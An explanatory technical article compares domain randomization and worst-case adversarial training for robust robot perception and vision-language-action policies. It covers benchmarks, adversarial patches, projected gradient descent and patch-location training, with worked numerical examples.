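# Domain randomization and worst-case adversarial training for robust robot perception

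## Average-case and worst-case training for robots that see

Domain randomization and adversarial training both prepare a robot's vision for images unlike those it learned from. In domain randomization, engineers train the model on scenes with random textures, lighting, camera positions and other properties, usually in a simulator. In adversarial training, they train it on inputs optimized, within set limits, to raise its loss, which measures how wrong its output is. Two papers gave these methods much of their present form. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, guided a real robot arm with a network trained only on crude simulated images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed adversarial training as a single optimization problem.

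Domain randomization lowers the average loss over many scenes, while adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst input an attacker could find. Both are useful for a robot in an ordinary room, and a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### From camera image to movement

The older approach uses separate programs for perception and motion planning. In Tobin and colleagues' system, a neural network received one camera frame, shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, and output the x, y and z coordinates of an object on a table. Off-the-shelf software then planned the arm's path to that point. The detectors located objects in real photographs to within about 1.5 cm on average, and the robot picked up its target in 38 of 40 cluttered trials.

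The planner receives only the object's coordinates, so any error in the detector's estimate carries over into the grasp. The size of that error depends on the training scenes. Tobin and colleagues tested detectors on real images that contained distractors, meaning objects irrelevant to the task. The average error was 1.8 cm for a detector trained with distractors and 7.2 cm for one trained without them. If the object is a mug about 8 cm wide, an error of 1.8 cm probably still leaves it between the gripper's fingers, but with an error of 7.2 cm, a finger lands on the rim or the gripper misses the mug.

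A vision-language-action (VLA) policy removes the hand-over by using a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam and Parsa (2026) explain that developers start from a model already trained on images and text from the web, then train it further to output actions. In manipulation, the policy usually also receives the robot's own state, such as the position of its joints. *FoveaVLA* (2026) describes the usual sequence. A visual encoder converts the images into tokens (lists of numbers, each describing a small square of the picture), a language model processes these together with the instruction and the robot's state, and a final component generates a "chunk" of upcoming actions. The controller can stop after the first few actions, take a new image and start again. *Mamba-based Selective State Space Modeling Improves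 the Accuracy-Complexity Tradeoff of SmolVLA* (2026) reports that a chunk in the small policy SmolVLA holds 50 actions of seven numbers each: three for the shift of the gripper, three for its rotation, and one for opening and closing it.

An engineer can check a detector's coordinates by measuring the scene, but a vision-language-action (VLA) policy need not output object coordinates, so a perception error may first show up in the robot's motion. That motion changes what the camera records next. If the arm has drifted left or tipped over a mug, the next image may show a situation that no demonstration covered, which makes the next action worse.

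Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, measured how long such damage lasts. They pasted an optimized image region into the camera frames of OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA policy, during long tasks in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot manipulation, then removed it and let the policy continue with clean images. After two seconds of attack, the policy could still finish the task in 36.2% of episodes, compared with 95.7% after a random pattern of the same size in the same place. When they left the images unaltered and instead added random errors to the actions, as large as those the attack had caused, the policy could still finish in 89.9% of episodes. The size of the errors therefore accounts for little of the harm. The attack led the robot into situations that equally large random errors seldom produced.

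### One table, two kinds of change

In a hypothetical setup, a robot arm bolted to a wooden table is instructed to put a blue mug on a tray. One camera looks down from a stand about a metre away, and another sits on the arm's wrist. The engineers recorded their demonstrations in daylight, with only the mug and tray on the table. The robot's nominal task success is the share of attempts that succeed when nobody has disturbed anything.

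Ordinary changes to a scene, such as a lit desk lamp, a checked tablecloth or a stapler left next to a mug, can be enough to make a robot fail. Benchmarks now test for such changes routinely, and the visual changes in *Colosseum V2* (2026) include light colour, table texture, background, distractors and camera pose. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied LIBERO scenes along seven such dimensions. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97.1% to 92.4% with new background textures, 85.8% with new lighting and 59.7% with a moved camera. The success rate of π0, another widely used vision-language-action (VLA) policy, fell from 94.2% to 15.8% when the camera moved.

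Newer models do better, though unevenly. NEO-VLA reached a weighted total of 89.7% on the same benchmark, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *NEO‑VLA推出原生视觉‑语言‑动作机器人策略* (2026). The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lost only 1.6 points when the lighting changed and 1.1 when the background changed, but its success rate dropped to 9.8% when the camera pose changed.

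Suppose a visitor slides a printed sheet under the mug. It looks like a square of coloured noise to a person, but its pixels were optimized to make a robot fail. This is called an optimized patch. Brown, Mané and colleagues introduced the idea in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). An image classifier labelled their photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put a printed sticker on the table, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. Pasting in a picture of a real toaster worked much less well, so the sticker did not work by looking like a toaster to people.

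Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, tested something very close to the visitor's trick in simulation, with a 25 cm square under the object that the robot had to handle. The policy π0 succeeded in 93% of trials on the clean table, 76% with a square of random colours, and 24% with the optimized square. The random square measures the effect of putting any strange object under the mug, which accounts for about 17 of the 69 percentage points lost. The other 52 come from the choice of pixels. Position also mattered, since π0 still succeeded in 77% of trials when the same optimized square was at the lower right of the table, as seen by the main camera. Liu and colleagues had optimized the patch against a different policy, FastWAM, without using anything from π0. Printed versions of their patches also disrupted a real robot.

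These figures suggest that the amount of damage is a poor way to tell the two kinds of change apart. A moved camera cut π0 to 15.8%, lower than the patch did, though in a different test. The two kinds differ in where they come from. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines adversarial examples as inputs that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, whatever they look like. The tablecloth does not fit this definition, because nobody used the robot's weights to choose one that would cause a mistake.

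### The two objectives

Domain randomization aims at a low average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim P}\big[\,L(\theta, x_{\xi}, y_{\xi})\,\big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, which training adjusts, and ξ stands for the scene parameters, the numbers that define one simulated scene, such as the direction of the lamp, the texture of the cloth and the position of the mug. P is the probability distribution from which the engineers draw ξ. Most commonly, according to *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020), they make every value in a chosen range equally likely. From ξ the simulator renders an image x<sub>ξ</sub> and supplies the right answer y<sub>ξ</sub>, which is the mug's true position for a detector and the correct action for a VLA policy. L is the loss, which for the detector of Tobin and colleagues grew with the distance between the estimated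 and true positions. 𝔼 is the average over all draws.

Adversarial training aims at a low maximum. In the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

D is the distribution of undisturbed images x with their correct answers y, δ is a perturbation (a change to the image), and S is the perturbation set, which contains every change an attacker is assumed to be able to make. For each image, the maximum is taken over S, and looking for the perturbation that raises the loss most is called the inner search. The formula still averages over images, so "worst case" means the worst change to each image, not the worst image. A patch replaces the pixels it covers instead of being added to them.

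The two formulas differ in what varies (scene parameters in one, changes to a finished image in the other) and in how they combine the losses. Applying both combination rules to the same five scenes, with invented losses, isolates the effect of the second difference.

| Scene | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bare table, daylight | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Desk lamp on the left | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Checked tablecloth | 0.2 | 0.8 |
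| Stapler beside the mug | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Low sun behind the mug, glare in the camera | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| **Average, equal weights** | **0.6** | **0.8** |
| **Maximum** | **2.4** | **1.0** |

Model A has the lower average, but model B has the lower maximum. The average depends on how often each scene comes up. If glare makes up one draw in a hundred and the other four scenes share the rest equally, A's average falls to about 0.17 and B's to about 0.75. The two averages would be equal if glare made up 30% of draws. Each model's maximum is the same under all of these weightings because it depends only on which scenes are on the list.

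An average cannot exceed the maximum over the same set, so a low worst-case loss guarantees a low average loss. A's low average loss, however, is weak evidence of how it performs under glare. Mądry and colleagues make the related point that if the value of their formula is small, no perturbation in S can do much harm. This guarantee covers only perturbations in S and assumes that the inner search finds the worst one.

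The choice between the two rules depends partly on the consequences of failure. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) argues that average-case training can be unacceptable where safety depends on conditions that carry little weight in the average. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022), Robey, Chamon and colleagues argue that worst-case training tends to overcompensate for rare events and that the model gets worse on undisturbed inputs, as Model B does in four scenes out of five.

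For lamps and tablecloths, the dispute is mostly about how much weight to give each, since one could in principle count how often each turns up. The patch on the visitor's sheet is harder to fit into the distribution P, because an attacker who computes it from the trained model will compute a different one if the model changes. Gilmer and colleagues point out that such a procedure gives the defender no fixed distribution to learn. This is the strongest reason for including a maximum in the training objective.

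### What can change, and who could change it

Everything now hangs on S, and researchers have filled it in very different ways.

The classic choice is the pixel-bounded perturbation. The attacker may change every pixel of the image, each by at most a small amount ε. The set of allowed changes is called an ℓ<sub>∞</sub> ball. If ε is 8 on the usual 0 to 255 scale, a pixel of brightness 120 can take any value from 112 to 128, and a person would hardly notice. Almost nobody could do this in the room with the mug. *DPatch* (2018) notes that changing every pixel is usually not feasible against real cameras. The attacker would need access to the data between the camera and the model, and could then just as well swap in a different picture. The set is popular because it is simple to define and search, but experiments have to establish how relevant it is to a physical robot.

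A patch attacker may alter only a small region but may put any colours there. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) sets the limit as a maximum patch area. Liu and colleagues used a square patch of 50 by 50 cells with three colour values each, so the attacker had 7,500 numbers to choose. Anyone who can reach the robot's table can place a patch printed in colour. The patch attacker in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) cannot tamper with the model's weights, its training data, the robot's state or the instruction.

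Making the patch is harder than placing it, because it takes computing power and access to a model. That model need not be the one on the robot, as the transfer from FastWAM to π0 shows. The attacker also doesn't have to watch a whole run. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, computed a patch from only the opening part of the robot's movement, kept it fixed afterward, and still cut task success significantly.

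*AdvScene* (2026) points out that a printed patch also has to keep working as viewpoint, distance and light change. Attackers prepare for this by randomizing too. Brown and colleagues optimized their sticker for its average effect over random photographs, positions, sizes and rotations, so the attacker's formula also contains an expectation.

The last kind of set consists of changes to scene parameters. Here S contains every setting of the lamp, the cloth, the camera and the objects within stated ranges. Anyone in the room can make such a change, usually by accident, such as by bumping the camera stand or moving the tray while cleaning. The afternoon sun can also change the lighting, and an attacker could deliberately choose the worst position for the lamp. Moving a lamp may change most of the pixels in the image by far more than ε, so a model that withstands every pixel-bounded perturbation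 has no guarantee against it.

Adversarial defences need a mathematically defined set of perturbations, and *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) notes that this requirement had kept them from covering more general real-world changes. A simulator provides such a definition because it represents each scene as a list of numbers. *Adversarial Domain Randomization* (2018) used this to write a maximum over the distribution of scene parameters, so that training concentrates on scenes the current model handles badly.

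## How training on randomized scenes works

Once a scene is a list of numbers, engineers can make as many scenes as they have time to render. To train a detector for the blue mug, they would do the first of these steps once and repeat the rest:

1. Choose which scene parameters to vary, and a range for each. The lamp might stand anywhere within a metre of the mug, and the table might have any of a thousand textures.
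2. Draw a value for every parameter at random.
3. Render the resulting scene as a camera image.
4. Read the correct answer from the simulator, which already holds the mug's coordinates. Nobody has to label the image by hand.
5. Compare the network's estimate with that answer, adjust the weights to lower the loss, and return to step 2.

A randomly coloured table gives no clue to where the mug stands, so the network gains nothing by relying on its colour. The mug's outline stays informative in every scene. Tobin and colleagues reasoned that with enough variation of this kind, a real photograph would amount to one more random scene. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, write the goal as a condition:

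$$\text{supp}(p_{\text{real}}) \subseteq \text{supp}(p_{\text{DR}})$$

The support of a distribution, written "supp", is the set of images it can produce. The randomized images therefore don't have to look like real ones on average, as long as the real ones are included among them. A crude renderer never literally meets this condition, because none of its images matches a photograph pixel for pixel. The condition is better treated as a guide for step 1, where most of the difficulty lies.

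### Blocks on a table, cars on a street

Tobin and colleagues name Sadeghi and Levine's CAD2RL as the closest earlier work. Sadeghi and Levine trained a policy on varied simulated scenes and used it to fly a real quadcopter through hallways and open spaces. Unlike Tobin and colleagues, they took their textures from about 200 prepared, mostly realistic materials, and their task of avoiding walls required less precision than grasping a small block.

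For their block detectors, Tobin and colleagues gave every surface a random flat colour, a gradient between two random colours, or a checker pattern. Because this included the target, a detector could recognize it only by shape and size. They also varied the number and position of the lights and put up to ten distractors on the table. They varied the camera much less, placing the simulated one by hand roughly where the real one stood, then shifting it within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 cm and turning it by up to 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees). They kept the table's height fixed.

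The detectors' average error was 1.5 cm on 480 webcam photographs of eight geometric objects, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. Randomization had thus narrowed the gap between simulation and reality but not closed it.

Tobin and colleagues also retrained the detector with parts of the training method removed. With 10,000 training images, accuracy fell markedly when the scenes shared fewer than 1,000 sets of textures. At 1,000 sets, the 10,000 images gave about the same accuracy as 1,000 fully randomized ones, so the extra arrangements of objects had added little. More images helped when each had new textures. A network pretrained on real photographs became fairly accurate with 5,000 simulated images and kept improving up to about 50,000. With that much data, a network that started from random weights did nearly as well.

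Keeping the simulated camera fixed during training raised the error from 1.3 to 2.0 cm for an object alone on the table. The real camera never moved during the test, so varying the simulated one probably helped by covering the mismatch between the real camera and its hand-placed copy. Leaving distractors out of training, which greatly increased the error on cluttered tables, raised it only to 1.5 cm for a lone object.

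*Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data* (Tremblay, Prakash and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to finding cars in the street photographs of the KITTI dataset. The researchers placed up to 14 simulated cars at random positions and angles, covered them in random photographs, added cones, spheres and other distractors, and pasted the result over an unrelated background. They compared training on these images with training on Virtual KITTI, a realistic simulated copy of the test streets. The score is average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a detector finds more cars with fewer false alarms. The randomized images gave higher AP with two of three detector designs, but slightly lower AP with the best design (78.1 against 79.7). This is a good result for such unrealistic images, though the training set had 100,000 of them and Virtual KITTI only 2,500.

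Lighting mattered most here. Average precision fell from 73.7 to 67.6 with fixed lights and to 69.0 without random textures on the cars. Removing the distractors lowered it by only 1.1 points.

### Keeping scenes plausible

A distant car may cover only a few pixels, and the road beneath it helps to identify it. Randomly scattered cars offer no such help. Prakash, Boochoon and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Domain Randomization*, therefore drew each scene in stages, with the probability

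$$p(s)\;p(g \mid s)\;\prod_i p(c_i \mid g)\;\prod_j p(o_j \mid c_i)$$

Here s is one of about 20 scenarios, such as a suburban road with four lanes and a pavement. The global settings g include the road's curves, the sun's position and the camera angle. Each c<sub>i</sub> is a strip of ground, such as a lane or a pavement, and each o<sub>j</sub> is an object on one of the strips. Cars go into lanes, pedestrians onto pavements and houses along the side. Colours, textures and positions within a strip remain random.

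A detector trained on 25,000 structured images had an average precision (AP) of 52.2 on KITTI's hard setting, which includes small and partly hidden cars, compared with 24.0 for one trained on 25,000 unstructured images. Using 100,000 unstructured images raised the score only to 25.6, below the 43.7 from 1,000 structured images. Structured images also beat 70,000 real photographs from another driving dataset, but 6,000 photographs from KITTI itself gave an AP of 88.8.

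However, the structure has to match real scenes. When Prakash and colleagues kept every car within a lane, the detector did worse on parked cars and on cars in side streets.

Applied indoors, the same idea means that a stapler lies on the table and a mug is made of a plausible material. *InstructMove* (2026), a benchmark for robots that follow written instructions, gives each object a list of believable finishes, such as ceramic or brushed metal. It also changes all the lights in a room together so that the illumination stays coherent.

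### Ranges that widen automatically

Structured randomization still requires choosing how wide to make each parameter's range. In 2019, engineers at OpenAI automated this choice while training a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. Their method, automatic domain randomization, starts with a single value for each parameter and widens each range as the model improves.

Call the current range of parameter i [L<sub>i</sub>, H<sub>i</sub>], with every value in it equally likely. At the start, L<sub>i</sub> equals H<sub>i</sub>. The model trains on scenes drawn from the current ranges, while a second process repeats these steps:

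1. Draw a scene from the current ranges. Pick one parameter at random and set it to L<sub>i</sub> or H<sub>i</sub>, with equal probability.
2. Test the model on this scene and add its score to a list kept for that end of that range.
3. Once the list holds m scores, take their average and empty the list.
4. If the average is at least t<sub>high</sub>, move that end outward by a step Δ. If it is at most t<sub>low</sub>, move it inward by Δ. Otherwise leave it where it is.

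For the vision model, the score was the share of images on which every estimate was within a target error. Suppose the lamp over the mug varies from 80% to 120% of its normal brightness, t<sub>high</sub> is 0.9 and t<sub>low</sub> is 0.5. If the detector finds the mug accurately in 94% of scenes at the bright end and 70% at the dim end, the range grows only at the bright end. Unlike adversarial domain randomization, the rule doesn't search for the scenes the model handles worst.

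A vision model trained without randomization estimated the cube's orientation to within about 4 degrees in simulation but was off by 129 degrees on real images. Randomizing within hand-chosen ranges brought the real error down to 7.8 degrees, and widening the ranges automatically brought it to 7.5, so nearly all of the benefit for perception came from randomizing at all. Automatic widening made more difference to the policy that moved the fingers, for which the engineers also randomized friction and other physical properties. On the simpler task of turning a block, a policy trained with automatic ranges averaged 13.3 successful turns in a row on the real hand, compared with 2.7 for one trained for the same time with hand-chosen ranges, though each policy had only ten trials.

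Policies also learned faster when the engineers started with narrow ranges instead of training on wide, fixed ranges from the outset. Wider fixed ranges slowed learning further.

### Varied demonstrations for VLA policies

Step 4 of the loop is harder for a VLA policy. The simulator can supply the mug's position, but the policy needs the correct action, which has to come from a demonstration by a person or a program. *DexJoCo* (2026), a simulated benchmark for dexterous robot hands, replays each demonstration under new lights, tabletop textures and camera positions. The recorded actions remain correct because nothing in the scene has moved. If the table is higher or the mug stands elsewhere, the recorded actions miss, and the engineers need a new demonstration. Changes of appearance therefore take much less work to add than changes of layout.

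In *RoboTwin 2.0*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) had language models write the programs that perform the demonstrations, which makes new layouts practical too. Their simulator for two-armed robots varies clutter, lighting, background textures, table height and the wording of instructions. They trained two policies, RDT and π0, on 9,600 demonstrations from either clean or randomized scenes, fine-tuned them on 50 clean demonstrations for each test task, and tested them in randomized scenes. Randomized training still helped after fine-tuning on clean scenes, although most trials failed. RDT succeeded in 14.6% of trials after clean training and 24.8% after randomized training, while π0 succeeded in 24.9% and 29.1%, respectively.

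In a real-robot experiment, Chen and colleagues trained RDT on ten real demonstrations per task, with or without 1,000 randomized simulated ones. On cluttered tables with unfamiliar backgrounds, adding the simulated data raised success from 9% to 42%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of randomization, because the policy trained with simulated data also had a hundred times as many demonstrations. A fair comparison would give the other policy 1,000 simulated demonstrations without randomization.

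For LIBERO-Plus, Fei and colleagues replayed existing demonstrations in altered scenes and kept the more than 20,000 that still succeeded. They then trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT further on this set. The table shows its success rates on the benchmark before and after this training.

| Change in the test | Before | After | Varied in the new training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 55.6% | 92.8% | Yes |
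| Sensor noise | 78.6% | 89.3% | Yes |
| Object layout | 68.7% | 77.6% | Distractors only |
| Robot's starting pose | 21.7% | 30.3% | No |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.0% | 85.8% | Yes |
| Background | 91.0% | 93.9% | Yes |
| Lighting | 92.7% | 94.9% | Yes |

Some of these gains may come simply from the additional training. The camera angles used in training differed from the test angles by only 5 degrees, so the camera result shows only that the policy can learn to cope with moved cameras when it has seen very similar angles.

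The cleanest comparison of the kinds of variation comes from Jin and colleagues. They trained OpenVLA-OFT in the RoboTwin simulator, varying the kind of variation but always using 100 demonstrations per task. They tested the policies on a real robot without any real training data, in more than 10,000 trials across the whole study. The table gives success rates on the real robot, averaged over five tasks.

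| What varied in training | Real-world success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.2% |
| Distractors | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 12.9% |
| Background | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 20.8% |
| Table height | 26.6% |
| All five | 37.8% |

Randomizing table height and camera position, the two geometric changes, helped most. Jin and colleagues suggest that this variation ties what the policy sees more closely to how it moves. There may also be a simpler reason. A real table and camera never exactly match their simulated positions, so every real trial includes a small geometric change, while only some include a new tablecloth.

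Varying a scene within a demonstration also helped. When Jin and colleagues drew a new background for every frame instead of once per demonstration, average success rose from 15.4% to 21.0%. Doing the same for the camera raised it from 20.8% to 26.7%, but for lighting the gain was less than one percentage point. They kept table height and distractors constant within each demonstration, because a table that changed height between frames would ruin the motion.

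*VLK* (2026) found the opposite ranking, with random lighting helping more than random cameras. It tested how well a humanoid robot walked in a simulated lab while both the lighting and the camera varied. Success was 41% without randomization, 48% with random cameras, 87% with random lighting and 90% with both. Lighting also mattered most for Tremblay and colleagues' car detector. Such rankings seem to depend on the task and on what differs between training and test, so an engineer can't assume that one robot's ranking will hold for another.

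### Where the method breaks

The range of variation in training can be too narrow for a policy to handle new conditions. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, recorded real demonstrations with three cameras at once and trained a policy on all three views. The policy succeeded in 80 of 90 trials from those camera positions and in 48 of 90 from three new ones. From the highest new camera, it failed all ten attempts to take headphones off a stand.

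Huang and colleagues did better by adding a penalty to the loss whenever the policy proposed different actions for two views of the same moment. This raised success from the new positions to 67 of 90. But the penalty didn't help in every direction. In a simulated test, it made the policy worse when they trained on cameras raised by 8 degrees and tested at 15 degrees.

Default settings can be too narrow in the same way. *ExStereo* (2026) used RoboTwin defaults that vary the table's height by up to 3 cm in either direction but keep the main camera fixed, even though camera position was the second most useful kind of variation in Jin and colleagues' experiment. Chen and colleagues added camera shifts of up to 1 cm for their own real-robot tests, but someone who bumps the camera stand could easily move the camera further than that.

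Ranges that are too wide cause other problems. The model has more to learn, which slowed the training of OpenAI's robot hand. In some scenes, the correct action also becomes unclear. If a second blue mug is added as a distractor, "put the blue mug on the tray" is ambiguous, and the recorded action looks arbitrary. Chen and colleagues therefore exclude distractors that resemble the target.

Training on varied scenes can also lower success in ordinary ones. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the policy π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus data with many camera positions, using only the main camera's images. Compared with fine-tuning on the usual view alone, success with a moved camera rose from 16.8% to 74.7%, but success with the camera in its usual place fell from 91.1% to 78.7%. They avoided this drop with a second dataset that showed each moment from both the usual position and a new one. Training on these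 pairs, without the penalty, gave 79.8% with a moved camera and 93.6% in the usual place. The two datasets differed in other ways, but the result suggests that engineers should keep plenty of ordinary scenes in the training data when they widen a randomization range.

A policy can also fail when a property that nobody varied in training changes. Fei and colleagues never varied the robot's starting pose in their training data, and the trained policy succeeded in only 30.3% of trials that varied it. They also didn't move the target objects, because automatically generated demonstrations for moved objects were unreliable. Automatic domain randomization can't fix this, because it widens only the ranges of parameters that someone has listed.

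A newer policy has almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall on LIBERO-Plus, with 96.2% when the starting pose changes and 60.9% when the camera moves. The overall score alone doesn't show this weakness, which matters if the camera stand gets bumped.

Robustness sometimes extends to properties that engineers did not vary. *ReShoot* (2026) used a generative model to change the look of recorded demonstrations according to edited text captions. Adding these versions to the training data raised the LIBERO-Plus score from 82.3% to 85.5%. Success with a moved camera rose by 22.5 points and success with sensor noise by 12.1, although the edits did not move the camera or add noise. The edited captions often mentioned lighting, but success under changed lighting did not improve, possibly because a word about light in a caption changes the illumination less directly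 than a word about texture changes a surface.

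## How training against optimized perturbations works

Domain randomization draws its scenes without consulting the model, whereas adversarial training needs the model's current weights to compute each batch.

The procedure follows from the min-max objective. For a single image, call the inner part φ:

$$\varphi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

To lower φ by gradient descent, one needs its gradient with respect to the weights θ. This looks awkward, since changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization, removes the difficulty. If δ* is the worst perturbation for the current weights, then

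$$\nabla\varphi(\theta) = \nabla_{\theta} L(\theta, x+\delta^{*}, y)$$

The trainer can therefore find δ*, hold it fixed and take an ordinary training step on the altered image. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum. Neither assumption holds for neural networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on perturbed images still fell steadily during training.

They looked for δ* with projected gradient descent (PGD), which makes up the first four of these steps:

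1. Start at a random point in the perturbation set S around the image.
2. Hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Move every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, put it back at the limit. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
5. Update the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image, keeping the original correct answer.

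Steps 2 and 3 fit into one line:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\text{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Here Π is the projection and sgn keeps only the sign of each number. Each pixel can change by up to ε independently of the others, so the search needs only the direction of change, brighter or darker. The method is called "descent" because it descends the negative of the loss, which is the same as climbing the loss.

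### One inner search by hand

In a simple example, a detector's camera has two grey pixels with brightness values x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>. The detector estimates a mug's distance from the left edge of the table, in centimetres, as 0.10x<sub>1</sub> − 0.05x<sub>2</sub>. For brightness values of 120 and 60, the estimate is 9 cm. The true distance is 8 cm and the loss is the squared error, so the loss starts at 1.

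With ε = 8, α = 2 and seven steps, the random start might add 3 to the first pixel and 5 to the second, giving an estimate of 9.05 cm. The gradient is twice the error times the weights, or 2 × 1.05 × (0.10, −0.05) = (0.21, −0.105), so the search brightens the first pixel and darkens the second.

| Step | Change to pixel 1 | Change to pixel 2 | Estimate (cm) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | +3 | +5 | 9.05 | 1.10 |
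| 1 | +5 | +3 | 9.35 | 1.82 |
| 2 | +7 | +1 | 9.65 | 2.72 |
| 3 | +8 | −1 | 9.85 | 3.42 |
| 4 | +8 | −3 | 9.95 | 3.80 |
| 5 | +8 | −5 | 10.05 | 4.20 |
| 6 | +8 | −7 | 10.15 | 4.62 |
| 7 | +8 | −8 | 10.20 | 4.84 |

The third step would have taken the first pixel to +9, and the projection put it back at +8. The same happened to the second pixel in the last step. The error has grown from 1 cm to 2.2 cm, and no other allowed change produces a larger error.

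For a linear model like this one, the worst error equals the ordinary error plus ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, here 1 + 8 × 0.15. Invisible changes can cause large errors because this sum can be large when there are many inputs, even if each weight is tiny. An image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 colour values. If each had a weight of 0.00001, an attacker with the same ε could shift the estimate by 12 cm.

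The search can also miss the worst perturbation. If it had started with the first pixel near −8 and the second near +8, the estimate would have been slightly below 8 cm. Following the gradient would then have lowered the estimate further, and the search would have stopped at 7.8 cm with a loss of 0.04. About one random start in 64 leads to this result, which is a reason to try several starts when testing a model.

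The weight update, with a learning rate of 0.00001, then moves the weights to about 0.094 and −0.052. This reduces the worst error to 1.36 cm and the error on the undisturbed image to 0.19 cm. Ordinary training would stop learning from this image once the undisturbed error reached zero, but adversarial training would continue because the weights would still let an attacker shift the estimate by more than a centimetre.

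### From 2017 to current practice

A neural network's loss has many separate peaks, so a gradient search might easily settle on a low one. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting PGD 100,000 times on each of several images. The searches ended at widely separated perturbations, but the final losses for a given image were very similar. This suggests that other gradient searches are unlikely to find a much worse perturbation, though an isolated one could still exist.

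Their main test on colour photographs used CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes. They trained with seven steps of size 2 and an ε of 8, as in the example above. The network classified 87.3% of undisturbed images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Under a 20-step attack, the adversarially trained network classified 45.8% correctly.

The multi-step search from a random start remains the core of the method, but many researchers now add the loss on undisturbed images to the objective so that the model keeps its ordinary accuracy. They also train on large sets of synthetic images and test with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, including some that need no gradients. A leaderboard copied in *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, lists a 2023 model that was trained with 50 million additional synthetic images and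 has 71.07% accuracy under AutoAttack.

Progress on this benchmark probably has a ceiling. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates that people classify only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because roughly a tenth of them no longer fit their labels. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also describes a plateau near 90% as models and datasets grow. The perturbation set should contain only changes that don't alter the correct answer, but even the standard pixel limit doesn't ensure this.

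### Patches, positions and viewpoints

In symbols, an image with a patch δ pasted into it is

$$\tilde{x} = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta$$

The mask m is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The gradient with respect to δ is therefore zero outside the patch. Inside the patch, ε no longer limits the perturbation, so the projection only has to keep each colour value within the valid range for an image.

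The patch's position is harder to optimize than its colours, because a mask that moves in whole pixels has no gradient. In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) tried moving the patch two pixels up, down, left and right after each change of colours, and kept the move that raised the loss most. They also used a version that needed less computation, in which they tried one random direction per step.

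The experiments used classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. The patch measured 8 by 8 pixels in a 32-by-32 image and was kept off the centre so that it wouldn't hide the object. Half of the images in each training batch had no patch. The inner search took 25 steps in training, while the attacks in the final test took up to 1,000. An image counted as an error if any of 33 attack attempts succeeded. The table gives error rates for attacks that optimize both the patch's colours and its position, trying moves in all four directions.

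| Patches used in training | Error, CIFAR-10 | Error, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| Random colours, random position | 99.9% | 79.9% |
| Optimized colours, fixed position | 85.1% | 93.9% |
| Optimized colours, random position | 63.3% | 16.4% |
| Optimized colours, position search in one direction | 62.8% | 10.4% |
| Optimized colours, position search in four directions | 45.1% | 10.6% |

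On CIFAR-10, patches with random colours gave almost no protection. Optimizing the position helped on both datasets, though on traffic signs the full search was no better than the one that needed less computation. None of this training greatly reduced accuracy on undisturbed images. On CIFAR-10, the error on these images stayed between 8.7% and 10.1% for every model.

However, trying four directions adds four runs of the network to every step. When Rao and colleagues allowed every method 50 runs per image, the ranking on CIFAR-10 reversed. Random placement with 50 colour steps gave an error of 35.7%, compared with 56.5% for the four-direction search with 10 steps. It also beat the 45.1% in the table, which took 125 runs per image. On traffic signs, the one-direction search still had a lower error than random placement, at 10.4% compared with 20.0%. So there is no general rule for dividing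 a fixed number of runs between colours and position.

These training patches were new for every image, whereas a printed sheet stays the same. The training still helped against a fixed patch. When Rao and colleagues attacked with a single patch optimized to work across many images, the error was 74.8% for the ordinary model and 9.1% for the model trained with the four-direction search.

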